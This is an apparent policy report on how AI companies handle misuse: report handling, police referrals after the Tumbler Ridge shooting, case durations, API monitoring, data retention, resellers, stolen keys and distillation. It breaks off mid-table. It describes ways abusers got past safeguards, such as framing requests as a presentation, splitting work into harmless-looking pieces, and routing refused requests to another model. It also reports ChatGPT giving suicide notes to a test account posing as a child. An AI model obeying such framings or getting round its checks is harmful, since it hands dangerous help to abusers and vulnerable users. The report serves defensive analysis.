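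OpenAI's pages differ on how much flagged content its employees read. In April 2026, OpenAI wrote that trained personnel assess an account or conversation when its systems flag it. On its *Transparency & content moderation* page, updated a week later, OpenAI states more cautiously that its team "may review" flagged content. The cautious version is more plausible, at least for minor violations, because OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users.

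### Following leads

Organised abuse takes longer because it usually involves more than one account. Anthropic's team of investigators draws on its detection tools, its enforcement staff, public information and outside intelligence partners. OpenAI's investigators also search for certain kinds of abuse, such as scams, without waiting for a classifier to flag an account.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts in Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), investigators started with some AI-generated social media posts. These led them to a supposed think tank in Israel, a website of copied academic work, an index that ranked countries by "sovereignty" and favored Russia, and attempts to hide where the operators came from. Banning the first account at once would have stopped its posts sooner, but it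 might have warned the operators before OpenAI found their other accounts.

Other companies can shorten such investigations because they see different evidence. A social network can see that fifty profiles post the same story, while an AI company can see who asked for the story and what instructions they gave. Anthropic says it shares findings with governments and intelligence partners "when relevant". Tips also speed up detection in a way that hiring more reviewers for the existing queue would not, because they can prompt a company to look at accounts its own systems never flagged.

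### What happens to reports from users

People can report a shared conversation or a custom chatbot from within ChatGPT, and OpenAI also has web forms for harmful and illegal content. OpenAI says it aims to review reports "as quickly as possible" and will tell people whether it acted on their report "as appropriate", but these statements don't commit it to a deadline.

Reports also need sorting because people don't always choose the right category. In its filing for 2025, OpenAI says it acts on the violation it finds, even if the user reported a different one, but it keeps the user's category in its published statistics on notices. A response time for scams therefore covers the reports that users labeled as scams, whether or not OpenAI found a scam.

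The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) ran its field test of the web form in September 2025. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* says researchers created a ChatGPT account for an imaginary 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used it for two conversations, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. In some cases ChatGPT did not answer readily until the researchers added that the answer was for a presentation. Its responses included fictional suicide notes and instructions for very low-calorie diets.

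The next day, the researchers reported each of the 20 most harmful responses separately and then watched the girl's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI replied once, after seven days. The reply didn't identify which of the 20 reports it was about or mention any next step.

This is a poor result, but it doesn't show that OpenAI ignored the other 19 reports. OpenAI may have merged them, since they all came from one account and concerned two conversations, or it may have read them without replying. In the experiment on X, Qiwei and colleagues could check whether each picture came down. CCDH couldn't do the same, because outsiders can't see whether a company has acted on a private conversation.

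The complaint was also about the model itself, so there was no abusive customer to ban. The fix would have been a change to ChatGPT's safeguards, which may take weeks and would be hard for the reporter to notice. A report about a fraudster's custom chatbot might get a much faster response, but CCDH didn't test that.

A child who reports a problem and hears nothing for two weeks can't tell whether the review is slow or the complaint was rejected, and probably won't send another. The DSA also required OpenAI to confirm that it had received the reports if they counted as notices of illegal content. They may not have, because content can harm a child without being illegal.

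Reporting misuse is even harder for people who never used the AI service, since they usually can't identify the chatbot or conversation involved. Independent audits may provide better evidence of how companies handle reports. The law firm Slaughter and May lists these audits among the duties of the largest services under the EU's Digital Services Act, and ChatGPT is now in that group. An auditor could use a company's internal records to compare the date of each report with the date someone opened it.

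### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge before killing herself, according to police. Much of the attack took place at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's minister for AI on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then had to determine whether the user had broken the rules and whether OpenAI should tell the police. OpenAI decided that she had broken the rules and banned the account in June 2025. It did not tell the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

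She also had a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning banned users missed. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. OpenAI had flagged and banned her first account within the same month, which was reasonably fast, but the ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT and couldn't prevent an attack she was able to carry out without it.

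On 21 February, before the letter, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the ban. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them after the shooting, according to Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

Some members of OpenAI's safety team had urged the company to alert the authorities, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), which credits The Wall Street Journal with the original story. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention this internal disagreement.

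Accounts of that disagreement vary. Edelson, a law firm for the victims, says in its post *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the account and some of them wanted to contact police. In a lawsuit covered by Courthouse News, the plaintiffs claim that about a dozen employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm and suggested contacting police, but the company's leaders refused. The province of British Columbia alleges that the review team as a whole recommended a referral.

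Judging the triage depends on knowing how many reviewers wanted to call the police. If two of twelve reviewers did, the leaders may have settled an ordinary disagreement. If all twelve did, the review worked but the leaders overrode it, so better detection or more reviewers would not have helped.

Outsiders can't judge how alarming the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations looked in June 2025, because the chat records are still private. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia asked OpenAI for the records and OpenAI refused.

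The courts may eventually get them. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the Tumbler Ridge community that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Michigan Public (2026). The following week, families sued, including those of five children and an education assistant who died, according to Newsday. Witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more lawsuits at the start of September. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for these lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

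OpenAI asked the court in California to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The province filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September, claiming that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the shooting. No court has tested any of the allegations.

OpenAI has also changed its rules for referring users. Its earlier policy, as Edelson quotes it, required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The risk must still be imminent and credible, but OpenAI may now refer a user who hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised Canada a direct contact for its police, better detection of returning users, and regular checks on how sensitive its automated systems are to violence.

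O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. But O'Leary wrote this knowing that the user had gone on to kill people, so it's weak evidence of what reviewers would do with a similar account without that knowledge.

She also wrote that OpenAI was working with experts on the new criteria "several months" before her letter, so probably before the shooting. She doesn't mention anyone reviewing earlier bans as the criteria changed. If the new criteria were already in force, reviewing the accounts OpenAI had banned for violence might have led it to report this one to the police in time.

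### When should a company call the police?

OpenAI's main argument for a high threshold for referring users to the police is privacy. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell anyone else, and the vast majority will never hurt anybody. Edelson cites OpenAI's statement to the Globe and Mail that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. People who fear a police visit may also stop talking about violent thoughts, including to a chatbot that would have encouraged them to get help.

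Two referrals Anthropic made to police in 2026 show how hard it is to judge intent. In August, a Claude user wrote that he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. He later told a newspaper that he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September. Six weeks after his messages, a woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and later said she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her, and she said she used Claude as a diary. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) pieces both cases together from press reports. Even if both users were telling the truth, it's hard to blame Anthropic for calling the police.

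Lowering the threshold for reporting accounts to the police produces more false alarms for each attacker reported. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers see 10,000 accounts with violent conversations in three months, and five belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule, they report 200 accounts to the police, including two of the attackers' accounts. Under a looser rule, they report 2,000, including four. The looser rule leads them to report two more attackers, but also about 1,800 more people who would have hurt nobody.

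Whether that is worth it depends a lot on what the police do. Quietly checking their own records would do most of those people very little harm, while 1,800 visits by armed officers could do serious damage.

One argument for a lower threshold for reporting users to the police is that eight deaths from a missed attacker are worse than a large number of awkward conversations with officers. The police may also know things that the company doesn't, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened someone before, and this could change how an ambiguous chat is interpreted.

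Requiring imminent danger before referring a user to the police also makes early detection less useful. An account that a company flags eight months before an attack will rarely show an imminent plan, because there may not be one yet. If the company bans the user, it may never see the plan reach the point where the company would call the police, since the user can move to a new account or another chatbot.

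This favours a lower threshold for investigating a case, and perhaps a somewhat lower one for referring it to the police. OpenAI already investigates a small share of cases more deeply before any referral. It could also reopen old cases when its rules change or new information arrives. Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI shuts down their teenager's account over violence. An alert is less drastic than a police visit, though it assumes that the parents can help.

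Constantin reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, or over two a day. By comparison, it received 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of the year. The number of referrals alone doesn't show whether the new threshold for making them is right. OpenAI would also have to publish how many the police considered credible and how long each one took. Its first report on preventing violence is due in early 2027.

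Speed matters more for referrals than for most takedowns, since a referral is supposed to mean that danger is close. In the August case, the user wrote his threat on a Friday afternoon, naming a target and claiming to have a weapon. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday, roughly 90 hours later. A spokesperson said that the process had worked as intended. The 90 hours include detection time, so the messages may have gone undetected for most of the weekend, or an alert may have gone unread until somebody came in on Monday.

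## How long does misuse of AI models last before it is stopped?

The 90 hours in the August threat case can be calculated only because it became public when the user sent the message and when Anthropic notified the police. AI developers rarely publish both the start and end times of a case. They publish official response times, because EU law requires it, and detailed reports on a few cases their investigators chose.

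### What the official response times cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both filed DSA reports for 2025 on the EU's common forms. The first reports on these forms were due at the end of February 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. The reports include median response times, but these are measured from the notice, so even a very low median would not show how long the misuse had gone on before the notice.

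The figures also leave out much of what the companies run. OpenAI's filing covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom chatbots, a developer forum and the first version of Sora, a video generator. It does not list the API, so the figures would not include a fraudster who uses the model through his own software with an API key. They would also exclude anyone outside the EU.

Anthropic's filing covers only some features of Claude.ai, from May to December. Its enforcement figures include illegal web addresses that an outside search provider blocks in search results on Anthropic's instructions. Deciding whether to block a link is usually much simpler than working out whether a customer is a criminal.

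Comparing the two companies' medians would therefore mean comparing twelve months of data on five services with eight months of data on parts of one service. OpenAI warns that the data may not be comparable across services or periods. It also prints "N/A" for any category with only one notice, so a single serious report that took months to handle could be missing from the reported times.

These figures are also hard to check from outside. CCDH's 20 test reports fall within the period and region that OpenAI's filing covers, but CCDH can't tell whether any of them were included in the medians.

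### Cases with at least some dates

Threat reports, in which companies describe operations they have shut down, come closer to showing how long misuse lasts. The most detailed is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These operations include hacking, fraud, propaganda, surveillance and weapons design. The table also has one case from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025).

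| Case | What is known about its length | First lead |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, 2025 | At least 17 organisations potentially affected within a month | Not stated |
| Data thieves linked to the ShinyHunters group | One stolen API key in use for about three weeks | Not stated |
| Hacktivist attacking European parties and media, spring 2026 | One month on stolen API keys | Not stated |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Sites set up in mid-2025, ban in December 2025 or later | Anthropic's investigations in the region |
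| Writers for Russian state media | One active before Moldova's election in September 2025, ban in December 2025 or later | Anthropic's detection systems |
| Drone-swarm software, Russia | Work began in mid-May 2026, ban by the end of August | Anthropic's investigation |
| Platform reselling access to virus researchers | Flagged and banned in May 2026, back within days | A classifier |
| Bird flu researcher | Several weeks and thousands of messages | Not stated |

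Most of the operations in the table lasted for weeks or months. Anthropic doesn't give all three dates (the start, the first alert and the ban) for any case, so we can't separate detection time from response time. The virus research platform comes closest to having all three. A classifier blocked a request in May, and Anthropic finished its investigation and banned the accounts the same month, so the response took at most 31 days. The platform already served dozens of researchers by then and had probably been running for some time.

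The earliest possible ban date for the news sites and the state-media writers is inferred from the period that the 2026 report covers. On 11 September 2025, the fake news sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. If Anthropic disrupted the network in December at the earliest, at least 81 days passed between this fairly obvious sign of coordination and the ban. Anthropic may have noticed the sign only later, while reviewing the network's posts.

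Anthropic describes this as an early disruption because the sites had yet to attract a real readership. Between them they carried 8,913 articles or more, written in some 20 languages, but few of the ones Anthropic identified drew much response. The operation seems to have done little damage even though it ran for a long time.

The Moldovan case is less reassuring. A former editor at a Russian state outlet used Claude to write articles and, before the vote on 28 September, spread invented claims about Moldova's president. If the same inference holds, the ban came at least 64 days after the election, too late to protect the vote. This doesn't show that the articles influenced voters, and one matching Telegram post had only about 2,000 views.

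Some of the investigations began with outside tips. Of the nine propaganda operations in the 2026 report, Anthropic says it found seven through its own detection or investigations. A tip from the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner led it to the eighth, which supplied daily pro-Russian stories to a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI about a returning user on OpenAI's service led to the ninth, in Kenya. In 2025, public reporting had led Anthropic to many accounts that North Korean workers used to get and keep jobs at technology companies under false identities.

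The two tips are a small share, but the radio campaign might have lasted much longer if nobody outside had looked into it.

### What the published cases leave out

Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical. Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gives no broader figures on how much misuse it detects. The 2026 report describes only a few dozen operations, while Anthropic issued millions of bans in the same period.

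This selection could bias the durations in either direction. Accounts that are automatically banned within minutes don't get case studies, so averaging the cases in the table would make ordinary misuse look more persistent than it is. But the table also omits operations that Anthropic never found, and some of those may have been running for a year.

Published cases also leave out operations that ended on their own before anyone detected them. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of detecting any given operation each day. It would catch only 5% of operations that last one day, but about 79% of those that last 30 days. The published cases would then overrepresent long operations, even though a short break-in can be just as harmful.

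The cases also come from a company that looked for them and chose to publish them, so it would be unfair to treat Anthropic's list as evidence that Claude attracts more abuse than other models. A company that published nothing would have no embarrassingly long cases to explain. Martin quotes David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, as warning that companies will stop sharing such reports if nobody gives them a reason to continue.

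### Attacks that take hours

Three weeks may sound reasonably quick for an investigation into organised crime. It is very slow compared with the attacks themselves.

Anthropic reports that thieves linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into one software company and began taking data in bulk within hours. In another break-in, they went from one stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An operation against a software provider reached more than 40 of its corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

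A separate Russian-speaking group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, or about one every three hours. If the company running the model had stopped the group 24 hours after the first of these attacks, the group would have reached seven or eight targets, assuming an even pace.

That would have required more than closing one account. Whenever the group stole a customer's API keys for an AI service, it switched to those keys for its next attacks, so the AI provider saw the activity under the victim's name.

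The first break-in in a campaign like this will usually be over before a person opens the alert, so preventing it requires a safeguard that works during the conversation. A ban mainly protects later victims, and there can be many of them. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 organisations on the target list. If those break-ins were spread evenly over the month, a ban after one week would have spared about 11 of the 14. The true figure could be higher, because an attacker may spend the first week looking for weaknesses.

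The same calculation is less favourable for the three-week key. The thieves used it to compromise a French retail chain, probe another company, continue attacks on a nonprofit and work on a website selling stolen card data. It is unclear whether cutting off the key on day two would have prevented the attack on the retailer, because the published account doesn't include the date of that attack.

Fraud can do harm at a steadier rate. Over two weeks in April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented dating profiles. The studio used these profiles to send around 2.36 million messages and talk to at least 25,000 people. That averages about 169,000 messages a day, so each day of delay did roughly the same amount of harm.

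AI can also make attackers harder for everyone else to stop. Martin describes how Russia-linked spies used Claude to monitor whether security products had detected their malware, and to alter and redeploy it when they had. Anthropic found more than 20 targeted organisations, including Ukrainian government bodies and drone manufacturers. Security companies normally slow a group like this by learning to recognise its tools. With AI agents repairing those tools, the spies could, in theory, recover faster than security companies could update their products.

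An AI company's slow response therefore also harms other defenders, because some of their work to block the spies is wasted as long as the spies have access. Banning the spies leaves their existing tools in place but removes their fastest way to repair those tools, unless they can switch to another model of similar ability.

### When a ban waits for the investigation

If every day matters, it seems strange to leave a suspicious account open. Investigators may have good reasons to do it.

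An early ban can warn the abuser, who may then move to another account and behave differently. If the company watches for a while first, it may find the abuser's other accounts, the payment details they share and the organisation behind them, and then close all the accounts at once. With networks that resell access to Claude, Anthropic says it tries to attribute the activity to a specific organisation "instead of banning proxy accounts individually". For propaganda, it describes banning accounts first and attributing the activity afterwards.

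So Anthropic delays at least some bans until it identifies who is behind the accounts, though it doesn't publish how long these delays last. It has some evidence that banning only some of the accounts involved fails. When it closed nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, the traffic quickly moved to a second group of accounts.

How much misuse a delay allows depends on how many accounts the abuser has, which investigators don't know when they start. If he has plenty of spares, banning the first account immediately prevents very little. If it is his only account, each day of waiting allows a full day of misuse that the company could have prevented.

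The size of an operation is a poor guide to how many accounts it uses. One account was behind all 70 fake news sites, while a man in Bangladesh who produced invented political stories, apparently by himself, rotated through 29. The Russian group building drone software had nine accounts but used eight only for ordinary freelance work.

When an abuser can return easily, the case for waiting before a ban rests mostly on what investigators learn in the meantime, and much less on the ban itself. As a hypothetical example, suppose that investigators watch an abuser's only account for ten days before banning it, and that he would return three days after any ban. Waiting allows ten more days of misuse. If the investigators learn nothing useful, waiting achieves nothing, because an immediate ban would also have stopped him for three days. But if they learn to recognise his methods, and so find his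 next account in ten days instead of 30, waiting prevents 20 days of later misuse.

How long a company can justify investigating before it stops a user also depends on what the user is doing. At the pace of the group that targeted AI companies, a ten-day wait would allow about 75 more attacks. That would be very hard to justify to the 75 victims, even if the investigation mapped the whole network. Ten more days of fake news that almost nobody reads would do much less harm, though it might do more in the week before an election.

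As a middle course, a company can block the dangerous requests and keep watching the account. Something close to this happened with the virus research platform. Anthropic's classifier had blocked every exchange linked to the worrying grant application, which concerned research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous, but investigators still looked into who was behind it. The delay before the ban was therefore less harmful than it would have been with a hacker whose requests Claude was answering.

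Blocking does alert the abuser. The platform's developer noticed the refusals and built a system that sent such requests to a competitor's model. Classifiers can also miss a project split into harmless-looking pieces. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian hacker, but Anthropic says its safeguards worked less consistently when he spread the work over smaller sessions.

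Companies can also warn victims during an investigation. Anthropic contacted victims, authorities and other companies in the ShinyHunters case. A victim who replaces a stolen key ends the misuse of that key, even if the AI company is still investigating. Being able to warn victims early seems like the best reason not to keep an investigation secret for long, though an attacker who is still inside the victim's systems could see the warning.

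### Safeguards change what the time means

How long an account lasts doesn't show how much help its user got. The bird flu researcher exchanged messages with Claude for several weeks, while one break-in lasted three hours. But the researcher used only Anthropic's weakest class of models, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked this type of research. When Anthropic retired one of the weak models, the researcher moved to another.

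Anthropic estimates that the models gave mostly clerical help with data and planning, and substantially less help than a stronger model could have. The company is assessing its own safeguards, and outsiders can't check the estimate against the conversations. The researcher's choice of models is at least consistent with it, since someone with unrestricted access to a much better model would have little reason to spend weeks using a weaker one.

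The opposite can happen when a safeguard doesn't cover the subject. A customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for work on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the proposed research was about weakening a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The reseller's account served more than a dozen customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. If this was misuse, the useful part was finished in about an hour, before any realistic human review could have stopped it.

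If a company restricts a capability in advance, it doesn't have to race to stop misuse. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with strict limits on biology, and argues that companies should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users they have vetted. Many legitimate scientists would then have to wait for approval or do without. But when a task takes only an hour, vetting the user beforehand may be the only check a human reviewer has time to make.

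### After the ban

A ban doesn't always end the misuse. The operator of the virus research platform regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers kept reaching Claude through Anthropic's business partners, under arrangements where nobody stores the conversations. The research on the mosquito-borne virus continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

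In September, Anthropic was still banning accounts connected to the platform, more than three months after the original bans. The response took at most a month by the usual definition, but it was still incomplete if measured until the operator lost access.

Some tools built by misusing a model can run without it. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on local computers with a different AI model, so Anthropic's ban interrupted the programming but did not affect the finished system. A group in Yemen that used Claude for missile software had similarly built a simulation toolkit that it could run offline.

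Scheduled content can keep appearing after an AI company closes the user's account. The man in Bangladesh had a program for queuing videos on YouTube a month ahead. If the queue was full when Anthropic closed his last account, new videos could have kept appearing for weeks, and only YouTube could have stopped them.

Ending the misuse earlier would have helped in all three cases, but to very different degrees. In Bangladesh, a ban one week sooner might have prevented a week of videos. In Mali, a ban even one day before the system first worked without Claude could have delayed it or forced the consultant to find another model. Once the system worked without Claude, a ban changed little for the people under surveillance.

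## Why are abusive API customers hard to detect and keep out?

The operator of the virus research platform regained access because a ban applies to an account, and a person can get another. API customers pose a further problem because one account may carry requests from thousands of people.

Suppose a firm sells a homework helper built on an AI model and has 20,000 pupils using it. Their requests all reach the AI company under the firm's API key, which identifies the firm but not the pupil. If 30 of the day's 50,000 requests ask how to make a poison, they make up 0.06% of the firm's traffic, and they could come from 30 curious teenagers or one dangerous adult. If the AI company could see that a single user had sent all 30, plus ten harmless requests, it would know that 75% of that user's requests were about making poison.

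### What the deployer can see

API customers can close part of this gap by labeling each request with a code for its end user. OpenAI's *Safety checks* page recommends hashing the user's email address or account number, which gives the same code every time without revealing who the person is. The codes are optional at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Safety checks* and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*. Some firms reach AI models through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to several AI companies. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how a gateway can pass the codes along.

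If a customer's requests to GPT-5 or a later model repeatedly score as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. If the customer supplies codes that identify its end users, OpenAI can block just the one user instead. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out a similar rule for models with strong hacking abilities, with human review and warnings before an individual user loses access.

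An honest firm can use the seven days to find the culprit, but a customer who set up a firm to commit abuse also gets a week's notice. The errors should stop some of the requests in the meantime.

The codes that identify an API customer's users only work if the customer cooperates. A dishonest customer can invent a new code each time OpenAI blocks one. Even when the customer is honest, a blocked user may sign up again, and OpenAI leaves it to the customer to prevent that. Mistaken blocks are also hard to undo, because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual code.

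Knowing who sent a request doesn't reveal why they sent it. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for signs of the most dangerous users among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. Technical skill and the number of hacking techniques each explained less than a tenth of the variation in risk. Accounts that used the API were no riskier than those that used the chat application or the coding tool.

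The best single sign was a request for help moving from one computer to another inside a network the user had already entered. Only 54 accounts made such a request, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this modest difference may come from the scoring, since hands-on help raises the model's contribution. The sample also contains no innocent accounts, so it can't be used to estimate how many legitimate security testers the same sign would flag.

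The deployer may also see only part of a task. OpenAI (2025) banned a group of accounts that it linked to one Russian-speaking malware developer, who had spread the work across them. Abusers also combine models from different companies. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a propaganda operation that had returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. The studio behind the 4,700 fake dating profiles used Claude for the conversations and other companies' models for the rest. No single company would have had the full record of either operation.

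### Contracts that limit what the deployer keeps

A deployer can look for patterns across requests only if it keeps a record of them. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, and Google keeps them for 55. A 30-day log holds only the last third of a three-month operation, unless someone flagged the earlier part in time to preserve it.

Some customers, such as banks and hospitals, don't want an AI company to keep their data. Under a "zero data retention" contract, OpenAI doesn't store prompts or answers after processing a request, and its employees can't review them. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the safety systems for these customers checked each interaction separately, so they could easily miss a harmful project split into harmless-looking pieces.

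Anthropic does not allow zero retention for its strongest models, because some misuse can only be detected across many requests. According to its *Covered Models* page, the company must keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days. The rule has applied since Fable 5 came out in June 2026, wherever a customer buys the model.

In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system designed to detect misuse across related interactions while keeping its promise of zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explains that the system sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI says the customer has to provide the storage, and it reserves the right to exclude particular models from zero retention.

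Anthropic has since moved in the same direction with its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Customers can also choose fully automated review, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The rollout began in autumn 2026. Until it reaches them, eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, which partly reopens the gap that the 30-day rule was meant to close. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check those customers' requests, and the company can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it.

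These systems may detect more misuse than checks on single requests, but neither company has published how much more. They could also leave investigators with less to read. An automated signal may be enough to block a request, but investigators often need the details of the conversation to tell whether a customer is a criminal or a security firm. If the suspected customer has the only copy of the conversation, investigators may have to ask them for it.

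Microsoft has exempted some Azure customers from human review. It still emails them when its systems detect possible abuse, but no employee has read their prompts, so Microsoft decides what to do based on the automated score and whatever explanation the customer gives.

### When a cloud company sells the model

Many businesses buy AI models from a cloud company rather than from the developer. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For cloud purchases, the cloud company has the contract and the billing details, while the developer usually knows more about how people misuse the model.

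Microsoft itself monitors the use of OpenAI's models on Azure. An employee who wants to read a flagged prompt needs a manager's approval and a secured computer. If the customer's service runs in the European Economic Area, the employee must be there too. These are sensible protections for confidential data, but they can slow a review. For example, a reviewer in Dublin can't hand an urgent case from a service in that area to a colleague in Seattle at the end of the day.

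Google both develops and sells Gemini, so it can act on misuse without waiting for another company. For serious violations, it may close a customer's access to other Google services as well as the Gemini API, which is a harsher last resort than most AI companies have. A customer who loses access gets a link to appeal.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, and Amazon, which sells access to it through its Bedrock service, have to cooperate. Bedrock customers had to accept data sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5, although Bedrock kept no data by default. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic asked Amazon to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users on 12 June, three days after their release, citing a US export control directive. A withdrawal over misuse would also have to go through Amazon. Customers who had turned on data sharing for those models had to turn it off themselves.

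Abusive customers are harder to detect and keep out when the abuse involves several companies. Okta, which sells login security, investigated a service called Poison Claude that resells access to Anthropic's models. Its operators opened Amazon accounts to get free credits for new customers, sent requests to Claude through those accounts, and put the website behind Cloudflare, which shields sites from attacks and hides where they run. Amazon could close the accounts, Anthropic could look for unusual traffic, and Cloudflare could stop serving the site, but none of them could see the whole business from its own records.

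Okta warned Cloudflare and Anthropic before it published its findings. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the main site but, as of mid-July, had declined to act on a second address the service used.

### Five kinds of abusive customer

The right takedown depends on who is abusing the service, which a deployer often doesn't know when it gets the first alert.

| Customer | Signals | Action that fits |
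|---|---|---|
| Deliberate violator | Harmful requests that continue after refusals and warnings | Close all of the customer's access |
| Careless business | Harmful requests from a few end users among ordinary traffic | Block those users and give the firm a deadline |
| Thief using someone else's key | A sudden change in volume, location or subject | Revoke the key, keep the account and tell its owner |
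| Reseller | Unrelated tasks from many people under one account | Close the account and look for others like it |
| Operator of many accounts | Shared payment details, timing or prompts | Find the linked accounts and close them together |

A deliberate violator and a careless business can look the same at first because both send harmful requests. Their reaction to a warning helps to tell them apart. An honest firm can do a lot within a few days. Anthropic suggests that firms require their users to sign up, restrict them to a limited set of prompts, and warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders. A dishonest customer can promise all of this and continue the abuse, so it makes sense for the deployer to cap the customer's requests until the deadline.

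When someone abuses a stolen API key, the account holder is a victim. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for usage he hadn't authorised, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone contained the fraud. If bills arrive monthly, the account holder may not notice the theft for weeks. Thieves also try to avoid being detected sooner. The hacktivist who attacked European parties rotated between stolen keys so that his requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

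Revoking a stolen key stops the thief, but it also stops the owner's product until the owner installs a new key. The interruption is usually short and far better for the owner than a ban, which could take down products unrelated to the theft. But a new key won't help for long if the thief got the old one through malware that is still on the owner's computer. Anthropic found criminals whose software kept collecting new logins as victims reset their old ones.

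Stolen access is easy to find. In August 2026, Okta analysed a batch of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. According to Kirk, it contained dozens of working API keys and thousands of valid session tokens for technology and AI companies. A session token is a file that keeps a person logged in, so someone who steals one can get into the account without the password.

Customers can limit the damage from a stolen API key before anyone notices the theft. If a firm caps its spending at $500 a day, a thief needs at least 50 days to run up $25,000. A firm can also list the internet addresses from which its key works, so that a stolen copy won't work elsewhere. OpenAI tells customers to set up such a list before they use GPT-6 Cyber. This protection doesn't depend on how quickly anyone responds, but it fails if the thief works from inside the firm's network.

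Resellers are harder to judge because many of their buyers only want a lower price or live where the deployer doesn't offer its service. According to Okta, sellers advertise discounts of 70 to 90%. An accidentally exposed page on Poison Claude listed 872 active users. Closing a reseller's accounts cuts off all its buyers, but those buyers have no contract with the deployer, and most could find another seller.

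People who buy access through resellers also take risks. A reseller can read everything that passes through it. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to "Claude", secretly sent the requests to a different model, and stole the buyers' real Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. A deployer that treats resale as a minor breach of contract may therefore miss one of the sources of its stolen accounts.

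### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

The largest networks of fake accounts in Anthropic's reports belong to efforts to copy its models. Developers often make cheaper versions of their own models through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. A competitor can do the same with another company's model if it collects enough answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report described larger campaigns.

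| Company | Exchanges | Period | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not stated | February |
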